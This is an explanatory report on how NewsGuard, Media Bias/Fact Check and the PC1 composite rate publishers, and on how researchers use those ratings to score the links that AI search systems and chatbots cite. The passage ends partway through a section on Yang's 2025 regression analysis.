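# Publisher reliability ratings as a test of the sources AI systems cite

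## How publisher ratings become a score for AI answers

A publisher reliability rating is a score or label that a rater gives to a whole website, rather than to any single article or claim, for the reliability of its journalism. Researchers take most of their ratings from two American organisations: NewsGuard, a company that two journalists founded in 2018, and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that Dave Van Zandt founded in 2015. For years academics used these ratings to estimate how much of the news on Twitter or Facebook came from untrustworthy sites. Since 2025 they have applied them to the links that chatbots and AI search now attach to much of what they write.

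### How links get into an answer

A language model on its own writes from patterns it learned in training. AI search adds a search engine, as Yang (2025) describes in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*. The software turns the user's question into search queries, the engine returns pages, and the model receives text from some of those pages and writes an answer that links to them. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, work in much the same way. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes a custom version of Google's Gemini model running alongside the company's ordinary ranking system, and the median Overview in its sample had eight links. Link counts vary more among chatbots. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) reports an average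 of 6 links per conversation for Perplexity and 20 for ChatGPT running GPT-5.

This process doesn't guarantee that the linked pages are good, and few readers check. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites a July 2025 Pew analysis in which Google users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. It also reports an experiment in which links raised people's trust in AI answers even when the links were wrong or made up. The choice of sources therefore matters even for people who never open them.

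Researchers grade publishers rather than individual pages mostly because it takes less work. Yang's dataset alone holds 366,087 links to 83,533 different sites. That is too many pages to fact-check by hand, but a rater can judge a site once and apply the judgement to every link that leads there. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on Twitter, gives this reason for using site ratings and adds that article-by-article classification is open to manipulation. It also cites research in which ratings of whole sources tracked the assessments of professional fact-checkers. The method comes from social media research. A University of Michigan tool, the Iffy Quotient, tracked the share of content from "iffy" sites on Twitter and Facebook, and Reddy and Ciampaglia (2025), in *MurkySky*, built a similar tracker for Bluesky. Studies of AI citations apply much the same procedure to chatbot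 answers instead of users' posts.

### How NewsGuard rates a site

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, sets out nine criteria. A site gets all of a criterion's points if it passes and none if it fails.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish seriously false or misleading content to a significant extent | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
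| Corrects errors regularly and openly | 12.5 |
| Keeps news and opinion apart | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Names who is in charge, with any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

The points add up to a score from 0 to 100. NewsGuard calls a site with 75 or more at least "generally credible" and one with 60 to 74 "credible with exceptions". It calls sites below 60 unreliable and advises "maximum caution" for those below 40. The company's browser extension used to show a red mark for scores under 60 and a green one for the rest. NewsGuard's *Note to Users* announced that the score would replace the colours, but many researchers still divide sites at 60.

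Under these weights, a site that fails only the criterion on false content scores 78, which is "generally credible". This is unlikely, since NewsGuard lists failing that criterion as one reason to fail a site on responsible reporting too. A site that fails both of these, the two heaviest criteria, but passes everything else scores exactly 60, which still counts as reliable. It would fall below 60 if it also failed another criterion, such as corrections or headlines. A site can also score 57 without publishing serious falsehoods, if it sources its stories poorly, never issues corrections and mixes news with opinion. Failing the last four criteria, on transparency, cannot by itself bring a site below 60, because together they are worth only 25 points. A score below 60 is therefore evidence of bad journalistic habits in general, not necessarily of publishing falsehoods.

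A site gets the points for any criterion that does not apply to it, so a site without advertising gets the 7.5 points for labelling ads. NewsGuard acknowledges that pass-or-fail marking makes some scores less precise. It also acknowledges a weakness in the last criterion, which is that a highly professional outlet will score 95 instead of 100 if it is in a country where journalists cannot safely sign their names.

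An analyst, who is a trained journalist, reads the site, looks into its ownership and financing, and drafts a "Nutrition Label" explaining each judgement. If the analyst thinks the site may fail any criterion, NewsGuard's practice is to contact the publisher for comment before publication and include the reply in the label. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review the label. A publisher that still disagrees can file a complaint, which NewsGuard posts on its website. NewsGuard says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. A score can therefore rise because a publisher has learnt how to meet the criteria, whether or not its reporting has become more accurate.

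According to NewsGuard's *FAQ*, the company has rated more than 35,000 news sources. It has hired about 50 journalists as analysts and aims to review every site at least once a year. It chooses sites using data on online activity and adds some influential smaller ones by editorial judgement. It says the sites it rates account for about 95% of the news that people read and share online in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Australia and New Zealand. That figure covers only news, but someone who asks a chatbot about a kidney complaint or a faulty router will get links to hospitals, manufacturers and forums, most of which are not news publishers. NewsGuard also describes satire sites and platforms that mainly host users' unvetted posts, but does not score them.

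NewsGuard earns its money from subscriptions and licensing its data, and its customers include AI companies. It accepts no fees from the sites it rates. Conservative US politicians accuse it of political bias, which it denies.

### How Media Bias/Fact Check rates a site

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) has a shorter list and a different rating method. Its *About This Data* reported 10,808 reviewed sources in July 2026, of which 9,850 were live. According to its *Methodology*, reviewers read at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories for each source, and often more. People make all the ratings, and a primary editor has the final say.

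The factual-reporting score combines four marks, each from 0 to 10. Higher marks are worse, the reverse of NewsGuard's scale:

**Score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness**

The mark for failed fact checks is close to a count. Reviewers add up the checks the outlet failed in the past five years, excluding errors it corrected and including cases of misinformation that MBFC documented itself, up to a maximum of ten. A site that promotes conspiracy theories or pseudoscience gets at least 5. Reviewers judge the other three marks against a written scale. In MBFC's own example, a site with marks of 4, 6, 7 and 6 scores 1.60 + 1.50 + 1.75 + 0.60 = 5.45, which falls in the "Mixed" band (4.5 to 6.4). "Low" starts at 6.5 and "Very Low" at 8.5, while anything under 2 is "High" or better.

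A count of this kind does not adjust for how much an outlet publishes or how closely anyone checks it. A large newspaper publishes hundreds of stories a week, and several fact-checking organisations monitor it. If no fact-checker has ever examined a small local site, its mark depends on what MBFC's reviewers happen to find.

MBFC also publishes a credibility rating, which is easy to confuse with its factual-reporting rating. A site gets up to 4 points for factual reporting, up to 3 for lack of political bias, up to 2 for traffic and 1 for having existed for ten years. Sites in countries that restrict the press lose points. A total of 6 or more is "High" and 2 or less is "Low", but any source that MBFC classes as questionable, conspiracy or pseudoscience is "Low" whatever its total. In MBFC's July 2026 counts, 1,365 sources had a factual-reporting level of "Low" or "Very Low", while 3,160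 had low credibility. A researcher who writes only that a chatbot cited "low-rated MBFC sources" could mean either group.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports a more practical problem with the same data. Of the MBFC ratings sought for the study, 51% were available only as category labels, without a full numerical score.

### From questions to a rate

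The procedure begins with a set of questions. Yang used 24,069 real conversations between people and 12 AI search models from the spring of 2025. Xu and colleagues typed 55,393 trending searches into Google. Vykopal and colleagues took 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, on subjects such as vaccines and the war in Ukraine, and asked each chatbot about them both as a sceptic and as a believer. These three sets would probably produce different rates even from the same system, because a question about whether vaccines alter DNA brings up very different pages from a question about the Oscars.

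Next, the researchers collect the answers. Vykopal and colleagues automated each chatbot's public web page instead of using its developer interface, because the public version may filter disinformation more strictly. Xu and colleagues opened a fresh browser profile for every search so that earlier searches could not affect the results.

Researchers then extract the links and decide which ones to count. Perplexity, for example, lists the sources it retrieved on a separate page, but Vykopal and colleagues counted only the links in the answer itself.

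Each link must then be reduced to a domain, such as nytimes.com, because the lists rate domains. Usually this means cutting off everything after the first slash. That sometimes goes wrong, so Xu and colleagues developed a three-stage lookup. They scored sites with PC1, which Lin and colleagues derived from several rating lists in 2023. It gives 11,520 domains a composite score from 0 to 1. The program first looks for the longest matching path, because PC1 has a few separate entries for parts of a site. For example, facebook.com/news scores 0.833 and facebook.com only 0.407. If no path matches, the program looks for the exact host name. Failing that, it strips subdomains one at a time until two parts remain, so that en.wikipedia.org becomes wikipedia.org.

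The researchers match the domains to a snapshot, a dated copy of the rating list. *Friends as Sensors* used NewsGuard's database as it stood in September 2024, which overlapped with the period of the tweets. Some studies of AI citations use ratings that are older than the answers. Yang applied the 2023 PC1 scores to answers from 2025, and Xu and colleagues applied them to answers from 2026, so a site that went online after Lin and colleagues compiled the list could not have a rating in either study.

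Many links match no rated publisher, but a missing rating is not evidence that a source is unreliable. In the Google data, the unrated sources were mostly social platforms and companies' own sites, such as nfl.com, which is a reasonable source for football fixtures. Xu and colleagues left unrated links out of the comparison, while Yang kept them in a group of "unknown quality". Vykopal and colleagues rated some of these sources themselves, counting government sites and research publications as credible and social media as mixed. This brings more links into the calculation, but the added ratings are not MBFC's.

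The next step is to set a threshold for unreliability, and studies differ widely on where to put it. Reddy and Ciampaglia follow NewsGuard and call everything below 60 unreliable. In *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues (2025) count sites as low-credibility only if they score 30 or lower, and as mainstream if they score above 60.

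| Study | List | Unreliable | Rated, but in neither group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and Ciampaglia | NewsGuard | Below 60 | None |
| Nogara and colleagues | NewsGuard | 30 or lower | Above 30, up to 60 |
| Yang | PC1 | Below 0.5 | None |
| Vykopal and colleagues | MBFC factual reporting | Low, Very Low, satire | Mixed |

The two NewsGuard studies looked at the same social network in the same year but classified sites differently. A site with a score of 45 is unreliable in one study and belongs to neither group in the other. A site that fails NewsGuard's two most heavily weighted criteria and scores exactly 60 counts as reliable in Reddy and Ciampaglia's study but not as mainstream in the study by Nogara and colleagues.

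The last step is division, and the result depends on what the researcher divides by:

- **Rating coverage** = citations to rated sites ÷ all citations
- **Low-credibility rate, of rated citations** = citations to unreliable sites ÷ citations to rated sites
- **Low-credibility rate, of all citations** = citations to unreliable sites ÷ all citations
- **Low-credibility rate, of answers** = answers with at least one citation to an unreliable site ÷ all answers

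### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose a chatbot gives 20 answers containing 100 citations. Of those citations, 40 go to sites on the rating list. Four of the 40 go to sites rated unreliable, and they appear in 3 of the answers.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating coverage | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
| Low-credibility rate, of rated citations | 4 ÷ 40 | 10% |
| Low-credibility rate, of all citations | 4 ÷ 100 | 4% |
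| Low-credibility rate, of answers | 3 ÷ 20 | 15% |

All three rates are correct, and a headline could use any of them, but none gives the true share of citations that go to unreliable sites, because nobody has rated the other 60. Assuming the 40 ratings are right, the true share is 4% if all 60 lead to reliable sites and (4 + 60) ÷ 100, or 64%, if all 60 lead to unreliable ones. The gap between these limits always equals the unrated share, here 60 percentage points. Both extremes are implausible in practice, but the list alone isn't enough to determine where between them the true share lies.

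Coverage can also change a score when the unreliable links stay the same. If the chatbot's developers replace 40 links to unrated hospital and company pages with 40 links to well-rated newspapers, the list now includes 80 of the 100 citations. The unreliable share of rated citations drops from 10% to 5%, although users still see the same four unreliable links. A stricter threshold can also lower this share. If only one of the four sites scores 30 or lower on NewsGuard's scale, the original 10% becomes 2.5%.

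In practice, coverage varies widely. PC1 covered 60.4% of the links in Google's AI Overviews but only 48.6% of the ordinary results on the same pages, so even a comparison within one study can rest on unequal coverage. Nogara and colleagues could rate about 16% of the Bluesky posts that contained a link. Yang had quality ratings for 80.8% of citations to news outlets, but news made up only 9% of all citations, so his quality figures describe roughly 7% of the links in the data.

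Scoring by citation and scoring by answer also give different results in real data. For GPT-4o, Vykopal and colleagues report that 2.3% of classified citations went to non-credible sources, but 14% of conversations contained disinformation sources. The average conversation had 14 links, any of which could lead to a bad source.

### Reliable publisher, correct page, supported answer

A low rate on any of these measures describes only the publishers. A cited page may still be mistaken, or it may not support what the answer says.

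Raters acknowledge that a publisher's score does not measure the accuracy of each page. MBFC tells researchers to apply its data within their "source-level scope", and *Friends as Sensors* states that NewsGuard scores do not measure the factual accuracy of individual articles. Under NewsGuard's rules, a site can pass the criterion on false content if its mistakes are generally minor or it quickly corrects the major ones. A newspaper with a perfect score will therefore sometimes print something false, and a site with a very low score may reprint an accurate agency report. The scores still give a reason to expect false content more often from the low-rated site.

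The researchers use "groundedness" to mean whether the cited page supports the answer. Aral and colleagues retell a case from the University of Washington in which Google's AI told users that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. The study it referred to had found that risk in women who chose not to have an abortion. Even a careful rating of the publisher would not have caught this error. An answer that faithfully repeats a propaganda site has the opposite problem, because it is grounded but its source is unreliable.

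Measuring groundedness takes a separate procedure. Vykopal and colleagues split each answer into single factual statements, searched the cited pages for the five most relevant passages, and had a language model judge whether those passages supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither. They then repeated the judgement separately for credible and non-credible sources, so that an answer supported by non-credible sources would not count as a good one. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 statements from AI Overviews in a similar way and found 11% unsupported, most often because no cited page mentioned the point. They also found that source quality was largely independent of whether the sources supported the statements. If that holds more widely, getting a system to cite better-rated publishers would do little to make the cited pages support its answers.

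*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that, across the models in the test, how often a model cited sources predicted neither its accuracy nor its groundedness. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, gave at least one link in 98.3% of its responses, compared with 84.7% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Xu et al. and Vykopal et al. measure both how reliable the publisher is and how well the cited pages support the answer. Neither group checks whether the pages are accurate. That would require fact-checking every page, which publisher ratings were meant to avoid.

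## Whether the rating lists agree, and how often ratings change

A chatbot's low-credibility rate also depends on which rating list the researcher chose and the date of the copy they used. If two lists rank the same sites differently, or if one list's scores change from year to year, the chatbot's rate can change even when its links stay the same.

### Six lists and one composite

The main evidence on agreement comes from *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* by Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023). They collected ratings from six sources, mostly as they stood in autumn 2022, and rescaled each set to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

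| List | How it was made | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Journalists apply nine criteria | 8,178 |
| Lasser and colleagues | Researchers merged older lists | 4,767 |
| MBFC | Reviewers rate factual reporting and bias | 3,216 |
| Iffy index | Sites to which MBFC gives low credibility | 1,388 |
| Ad Fontes Media | Analysts from left, right and centre rate articles | 283 |
| Fact-checkers | Eight professionals say how far they trust each site | 60 |

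Lin and colleagues then compared the lists in pairs. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they have no such relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two lists have in common, which ranged from about 10% to 74%. Lin and colleagues describe this as substantial agreement, which overstates the agreement at the bottom of the range. Some pairs also had few rated sites in common. NewsGuard and the fact-checkers shared only 44, compared with 1,691 for NewsGuard and MBFC.

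Two lists can rank sites in much the same order and still disagree about which ones are unreliable. With a cut-off of 0.60, 80% of the fact-checkers' sites count as unreliable but only 29% of Ad Fontes's. This is partly because the fact-checkers rated many hyperpartisan and fake-news sites, while Ad Fontes mostly covered good ones. The scales differ too, as a few of the published ratings show:

| Site | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | PC1 |
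|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The lists give Fox News nearly the same score, but a cut-off of 0.60 classifies it as unreliable on NewsGuard's scale and reliable on Ad Fontes's. Yang's cut-off of 0.5 on PC1 classifies it as a high-quality source.

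To build PC1, the composite in the last column, Lin and colleagues first had to fill in missing ratings. The five lists with graded scores had supplied only 16,504 of the 57,600 possible ratings for the 11,520 sites, or 29%. The researchers estimated the rest with a machine-learning method called imputation. A program learns how one list's scores relate to another's from the sites that several lists have rated, and then predicts the missing scores. For example, Ad Fontes had no rating for the Huffington Post, so the program filled in 0.73. For What Does It Mean, a site that the fact-checkers rated 0.00 and MBFC rated 0.11, it filled in 0.37, which is higher than either of those scores.

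The sixth list, Iffy, names only bad sites. Lin and colleagues gave those a 0 and every other site a 1, so the site What Does It Mean has a perfect score in that column because Iffy did not list it. The other columns outweighed this, and its PC1 score is 0.15.

Different settings of the program produced different completed tables, and the researchers kept the one in which the lists correlated best. That choice favours agreement and affects PC1, but not the correlations of 0.32 to 0.86, which come only from real ratings. In support of the method, the researchers ran simulations in which it recovered missing ratings and PC1 scores "relatively well".

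The final step was principal component analysis, a standard way of squeezing many columns of numbers into fewer. Each site had up to 16 scores, because some lists rate more than one quality. The analysis looks for a single weighted sum of those scores that preserves as much as possible of the differences between sites:

**PC1 = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + wₙ × scoreₙ**

The method picks the weights that spread the sites' scores out the most, and the researchers rescaled those scores to run from 0 to 1. The resulting weighted sum, the first principal component (PC1), captures 68.21% of the variation in the completed table, leaving out about a third. It could capture nearly all the variation if every column ranked the sites identically, but would capture only 6% or 7% if the columns were unrelated.

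NewsGuard does not let others publish composites that include its ratings, so the public version of PC1 leaves them out. Lin and colleagues say that including them gives very similar results. But judging from the overlaps between the lists, several thousand of the 11,520 sites had a graded rating only from NewsGuard, so their public scores are based almost entirely on estimates.

### What the agreement proves

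The agreement among the six lists is less impressive because some of them copied from others. Iffy takes its sites from MBFC. Lasser and colleagues compiled their list for *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022), a study of the links in politicians' tweets. A related paper, *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts in communications* (2022), names the list's sources, which include MBFC, PolitiFact and BuzzFeed News. The 60 sites that the fact-checkers rated also came partly from PolitiFact and BuzzFeed lists. MBFC's judgements therefore enter the comparison three times, through its own list, Iffy's, and Lasser and colleagues'.

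The 68% figure has a similar weakness. At least six of the 16 columns are averages or minimums of other columns, such as the mean of MBFC's accuracy and bias marks. These columns are bound to correlate with the ones they come from, which raises the share that a single score can capture.

Some of the agreement seems to be independent. NewsGuard and Ad Fontes do their own reviewing, and their scores nearly match for both Fox News and Breitbart. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* compared NewsGuard with two lists made elsewhere. NewsGuard rated 88% of the sites on an academic list of fake-news publishers as unreliable and 99% of the sites on a list of mainstream outlets as reliable. But these are easy cases, and a list that separates Reuters from Natural News can still be a poor guide to the sites in the middle, which is where researchers put their cut-offs.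 Common Dreams, a left-wing site, got 0.75 from MBFC and 0.03 from the fact-checkers, and its PC1 score of 0.54 doesn't represent either rating.

Raters can also agree because they hold the same ideas about good journalism. PC1 includes marks for lack of political bias as well as for accuracy, so an openly partisan outlet loses points even if its facts are right. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that PC1 would contain any bias shared by every list.

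Agreement among the lists is no evidence about sites that none of them includes. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) found PC1 scores for only 40.9% of the 3,082 British and American sources in its data, though the sources with scores supplied 71.6% of the search results. Most Brazilian sources had no score, so the researchers had to drop Brazil from that part of the study.

### How NewsGuard's database has changed

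PC1 is a single composite from one period, but NewsGuard's ratings change all the time. Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, examined monthly copies of the database from March 2019 to September 2024. In that time it grew from 2,375 sources to 12,288. NewsGuard typically added about 137 a month and removed few. (The company now speaks of more than 35,000 news sources, so either growth has sped up or it counts more kinds of source.)

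The average score fell from 71.8 to 63.6. Lühring and colleagues attribute the drop to the addition of low-scoring sites, not to harsher scoring of existing ones. If the original sites kept their average, the new sites must have averaged about 62.

NewsGuard reviewed each site every 249 days on average, within its aim of once a year, but a site's score changed only about every 570 days. The company says in *Updates to Ratings* that it re-rates a site immediately after certain events, such as a change of owner or a high-profile error. Publishers can also ask for a new review once they have fixed a problem. Without such a prompt, a decline that starts just after a review could go unrecorded for about eight months. A new site has no score until an analyst reviews it.

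Coverage is very uneven between countries. American sites make up 76.1% of the database, leaving fewer than 3,000 for the other eight countries. The database included 406 German-language sources. Lühring and colleagues think the ratings have been reasonably stable since 2022, particularly for the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada. The Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025), a news item from their Vienna institute, reports that a manual check of American, British and German sites found that almost none with substantial traffic were missing.

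The ratings may be useless in languages they don't cover. For *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+* (2025), Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million search results in eight European countries. They could analyse only the 561,317 from Britain, Germany and France, because NewsGuard had no ratings for sites in Dutch, Polish, Slovak, Czech or Hungarian. A study of chatbots answering in Polish would have the same problem.

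The average American site scores about 20 points below the average German one, according to the Complexity Science Hub. A chatbot that cites typical local news in each country would therefore score lower in the United States, even if it chose sources the same way in both.

Lühring and colleagues tested how much the date of the ratings matters by repeating the earlier study of politicians' tweets with six copies of NewsGuard's list from different dates, and with a version that matched each tweet to the ratings for its own month. The results hardly changed when they used the full 0-to-100 scores, but varied widely when they divided sites at 60. The share of Republican politicians' links that went to untrustworthy sites was 2–3% with some copies and 8% with another. For the German party AfD, the share roughly doubled with the 2024 copy, almost entirely because one tabloid, Bild, had fallen below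 60. Breitbart also scores close to 60, and politicians often link to both sites.

They therefore advise researchers to use the full score rather than a yes-or-no label, or else to match each link to the rating in force at the time. They also advise researchers to state which snapshot they used. *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), their conference summary, also recommends using yearly snapshots once a country's ratings have settled, and checking whether any major source has entered or left. It treats ratings as settled if, over six months, average scores barely move and the number of sources grows by less than 5%.

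### Scoring 2026 answers with old ratings

If a researcher scores chatbot answers from September 2026 with a NewsGuard snapshot from September 2024, the snapshot will lack about 3,300 sites, at 137 additions a month. Many of the old scores will also be out of date. If each site's score changes at random, once every 570 days on average, 47% of sites will have a new score after one year and 72% after two. The true figures are probably lower, since some sites' scores must change repeatedly and others never.

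Most of these changes will make little difference to a chatbot's low-credibility rate, but one could change it a lot. In an invented example, a chatbot makes 1,000 citations to rated sites, 40 of them to sites scoring below 60, so its low-credibility rate is 4%. Another 50 citations go to a popular outlet that scored 62.5 but has since lost 5 points because it stopped naming its writers. The outlet now scores 57.5, which raises the chatbot's rate to 9%. The average score of the 1,000 citations falls by only a quarter of a point, which is why Lühring and colleagues prefer averages.

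Suppose the current list also covers 100 citations that the old one left unrated, and 20 of them go to unreliable sites. The rate becomes 110 ÷ 1,100, or 10%. If NewsGuard's recent additions resemble those before 2024, an old snapshot will tend to miss unreliable sites more than reliable ones, and so understate the share of the chatbot's citations that go to unreliable sites.

The 2023 composite is older still, since it combines ratings from 2022, about four years before the answers in this example. Even so, Yang found a PC1 score for 71.5% of the news sites that AI search cited in 2025. Established outlets still dominate news citations, and most of them were already on the lists in 2022. But a site that has been sold or has declined since then keeps its old score until someone recomputes PC1, which Lin and colleagues suggested doing regularly.

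Researchers still treat it as the truth. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026), for example, uses it as the standard for a system that predicts which sites are unreliable. That study sorts sites into three grades, with cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.66, so it classes Fox News as "questionable" instead of high-quality.

Outdated ratings are less of a problem when a study compares two chatbots over the same weeks, because both face the same gaps. They skew the comparison mainly if one chatbot cites new or recently re-rated sites more often. Trends are riskier to measure, since the share of unrated sites is likely to grow each year with a fixed list, and the rate can jump with an updated list because NewsGuard has re-rated Bild. Computing the trend both ways at least shows how much of it comes from the list.

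### One rating, many articles

Even a current, undisputed rating is weak evidence of whether any single article is reliable. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) gives the example of a story that was reliable and very similar to the BBC's coverage that day, but was labeled "unreliable" because the Daily Mail published it.

True articles from low-quality sites are not rare. Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, collected the most popular article of the day from each of five groups of news sites, three of them made up of low-quality sites. Six professional fact-checkers examined each article. Of the 139 articles, they judged 102 true and 37 false or misleading. If the five groups supplied similar numbers, about 83 articles came from low-quality sites, and more than half of these were true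 even if they included all 37 false or misleading articles.

The *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) shows an even smaller gap. It matches medical articles to claims that fact-checkers had examined, and counts a match as false if the article supports a false claim or contradicts a true one. For unreliable sources, 22% of matches were false and 17% true. For reliable sources, 17% were false and 20% true. Most of the rest had no clear verdict. Among matches marked true or false, about 56% were false for unreliable sources and 46% for reliable ones. The figures cover only articles on disputed medical claims, which people do ask chatbots about, and don't measure a newspaper's output as a whole.

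A true article in a good newspaper can also mislead. Goel, Green and colleagues, in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, studied tweets from 2018 to 2021 and found that people who shared fake news also shared certain mainstream articles that fit the same narrative. One was a Washington Post piece headlined "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". The headline was true mainly because most Americans had been vaccinated by then. A chatbot that cited the piece as evidence against vaccines would get full marks on a test based on publisher ratings.

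The usual reply is that site ratings save work: *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) calls article-level ratings preferable but uses PC1 all the same. There is also a statistical argument, which is that errors about single articles can cancel out over thousands of citations. If r is the share of citations that go to low-rated sites, and l and h are the shares of false pages among the citations to low-rated and high-rated sites, then

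**Share of citations to false pages = h + r × (l − h)**

If 30% of pages on low-rated sites and 2% of pages on high-rated sites are false, halving the share of citations that go to low-rated sites from 10% to 5% cuts the share of cited pages that are false from 4.8% to 3.4%. With the medical figures of 56% and 46%, the same change only cuts it from 47% to 46.5%. An average over many citations is therefore close to useless unless low-rated sites are much worse than high-rated ones on the subject in question.

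The formula also needs the false shares for the pages that the chatbot cites, which may not be typical of their sites. The most popular stories on Facebook are not typical of theirs. *The distorting effects of producer strategies* looked at 25 recent stories from each of 20 mainstream and 20 misinformation sites. Stories that people judged more accurate got slightly more engagement on the mainstream sites, but such stories got slightly less on the misinformation sites. A chatbot's search engine also selects pages, based on how well they match the question, so a question built on a false claim may well lead to pages that repeat it. Collecting more citations does not correct for this selection.

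A large sample can also contain very few low-rated publishers. *Friends as Sensors* had 4,789 pairs of links to rated news sites, but its estimates for scores under 50 were based on few links from few outlets. The paper attributes the differences in that range to the quirks of those outlets.

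## What AI search cited for real users in 2025

The 24,069 conversations that Yang analysed come from Search Arena, a website where visitors typed their own questions, read answers from two unnamed AI search models side by side and could vote for the better one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Search Arena* that 11,650 people in 136 countries took part between 18 March and 8 May 2025.

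Only 19.3% of the questions asked for a simple fact. The most common subjects of the English questions were comparisons of technology (22.0%), markets (12.3%) and fictional characters and the like (10.6%). The visitors had come to try out AI models, so they weren't typical users. Most of their questions had little to do with politics.

### A verdict on 7% of the links

The 12 models came from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Yang used a long list of news domains to identify the news outlets the models linked to, and counted outlets with a PC1 score below 0.5 as low-quality.

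| | Citations | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 366,087 | 100% |
| To news outlets | 32,865 | 9.0% |
| To news outlets with a PC1 score | about 26,550 | 7.3% |
| To news outlets with a score below 0.5 | about 2,200 (estimate) | 0.6% |

About 10% of all citations went to social media. Another 21% or so went to government and university sites, academic journals, encyclopaedias, technology sites, blogs and a few other kinds. The remaining 60.1% went to sites that Yang did not classify, because he sorted only the 200 most-cited domains by hand.

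### The three providers

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 22,476 | 14,464 | 27,588 |
| Citations | 40,037 | 68,392 | 257,658 |
| News share of citations | 19.1% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| High-quality share of rated news citations | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Top 20 outlets' share of news citations | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |

Of the rated news citations, 3.8% of OpenAI's, 7.8% of Google's and 10.3% of Perplexity's therefore went to low-credibility outlets. Perplexity also gave about five times as many links per answer as OpenAI. If PC1 covers 80.8% of each provider's news citations, 100 OpenAI answers contained about one link to a low-credibility news outlet, compared with two for Google and six for Perplexity. These per-answer figures are rough because Yang reports coverage only for the three providers combined.

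OpenAI's models relied heavily on a few outlets. Reuters received 22.8% of their news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. Without those two agencies, and with the same assumption about coverage, OpenAI's high-quality share would be about 93%, close to Google's. A system that cited only Reuters would score 100%, so a system can score well on this kind of measure by concentrating its citations on a few highly rated outlets. Yang considers concentration a problem in itself, because smaller outlets struggle to reach readers and readers see fewer perspectives.

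He also measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every outlet gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single outlet gets nearly all of them. The coefficient was 0.83 for OpenAI, 0.77 for Perplexity and 0.69 for Google. Perplexity cited 1,430 different news sites, compared with Google's 881, and cited many of them only once or twice. This made its coefficient higher than Google's, even though its top 20 outlets had a smaller share of citations.

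### How one domain lowers Google's score

Google cited indiatimes.com more than any other news site, in 4.3% of its news citations. It is the only site in Google's top 20 rated low-quality in Yang's table. The Times of India and the Economic Times both publish at addresses that end in indiatimes.com, so both newspapers get the same score. The Economic Times also uses economictimes.com, which has no PC1 score, so the paper's rating depends on which address is cited.

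Yang's published figures are enough to estimate how much this matters:

1. Google's models made 5,396 news citations, and 4.3% of those is about 232.
2. If PC1 covers 80.8% of the 5,396, about 4,360 have a score.
3. Of these, 7.8%, or about 340, count as low-quality.
4. So indiatimes.com supplies 232 of the 340, or 68%.

If the domain had scored just above 0.5 instead, the providers would compare like this:

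| High-quality share of rated news citations | As published | With indiatimes.com as high-quality |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Google | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| Perplexity | 89.7% | 90.9% |

Google no longer trails OpenAI. This result depends little on the assumed coverage, since Google's new share would be 98.3% if PC1 covered only 70% of its news citations and 97.0% if it covered 90%.

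The domain may still deserve its low score, or only one of its two newspapers may. The conversations are public, so a researcher could count the links to each newspaper and rate the two separately. Until then, Google's 92.2% mostly reflects how PC1 rates one Indian publisher. Perplexity's score has the same problem to a lesser degree, because sohu.com, a Chinese web portal, supplies roughly a quarter of its low-quality citations.

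### What the regression adds

Providers could also differ in the sources they cite because they received different questions. To account for this, Yang ran a regression on 9,098 question-and-answer pairs in which the question was in English and the answer had at least one news link. It estimates how the mix of sources in an answer varies with each feature, such as the provider, the user's country or the type of question, while holding the others constant.

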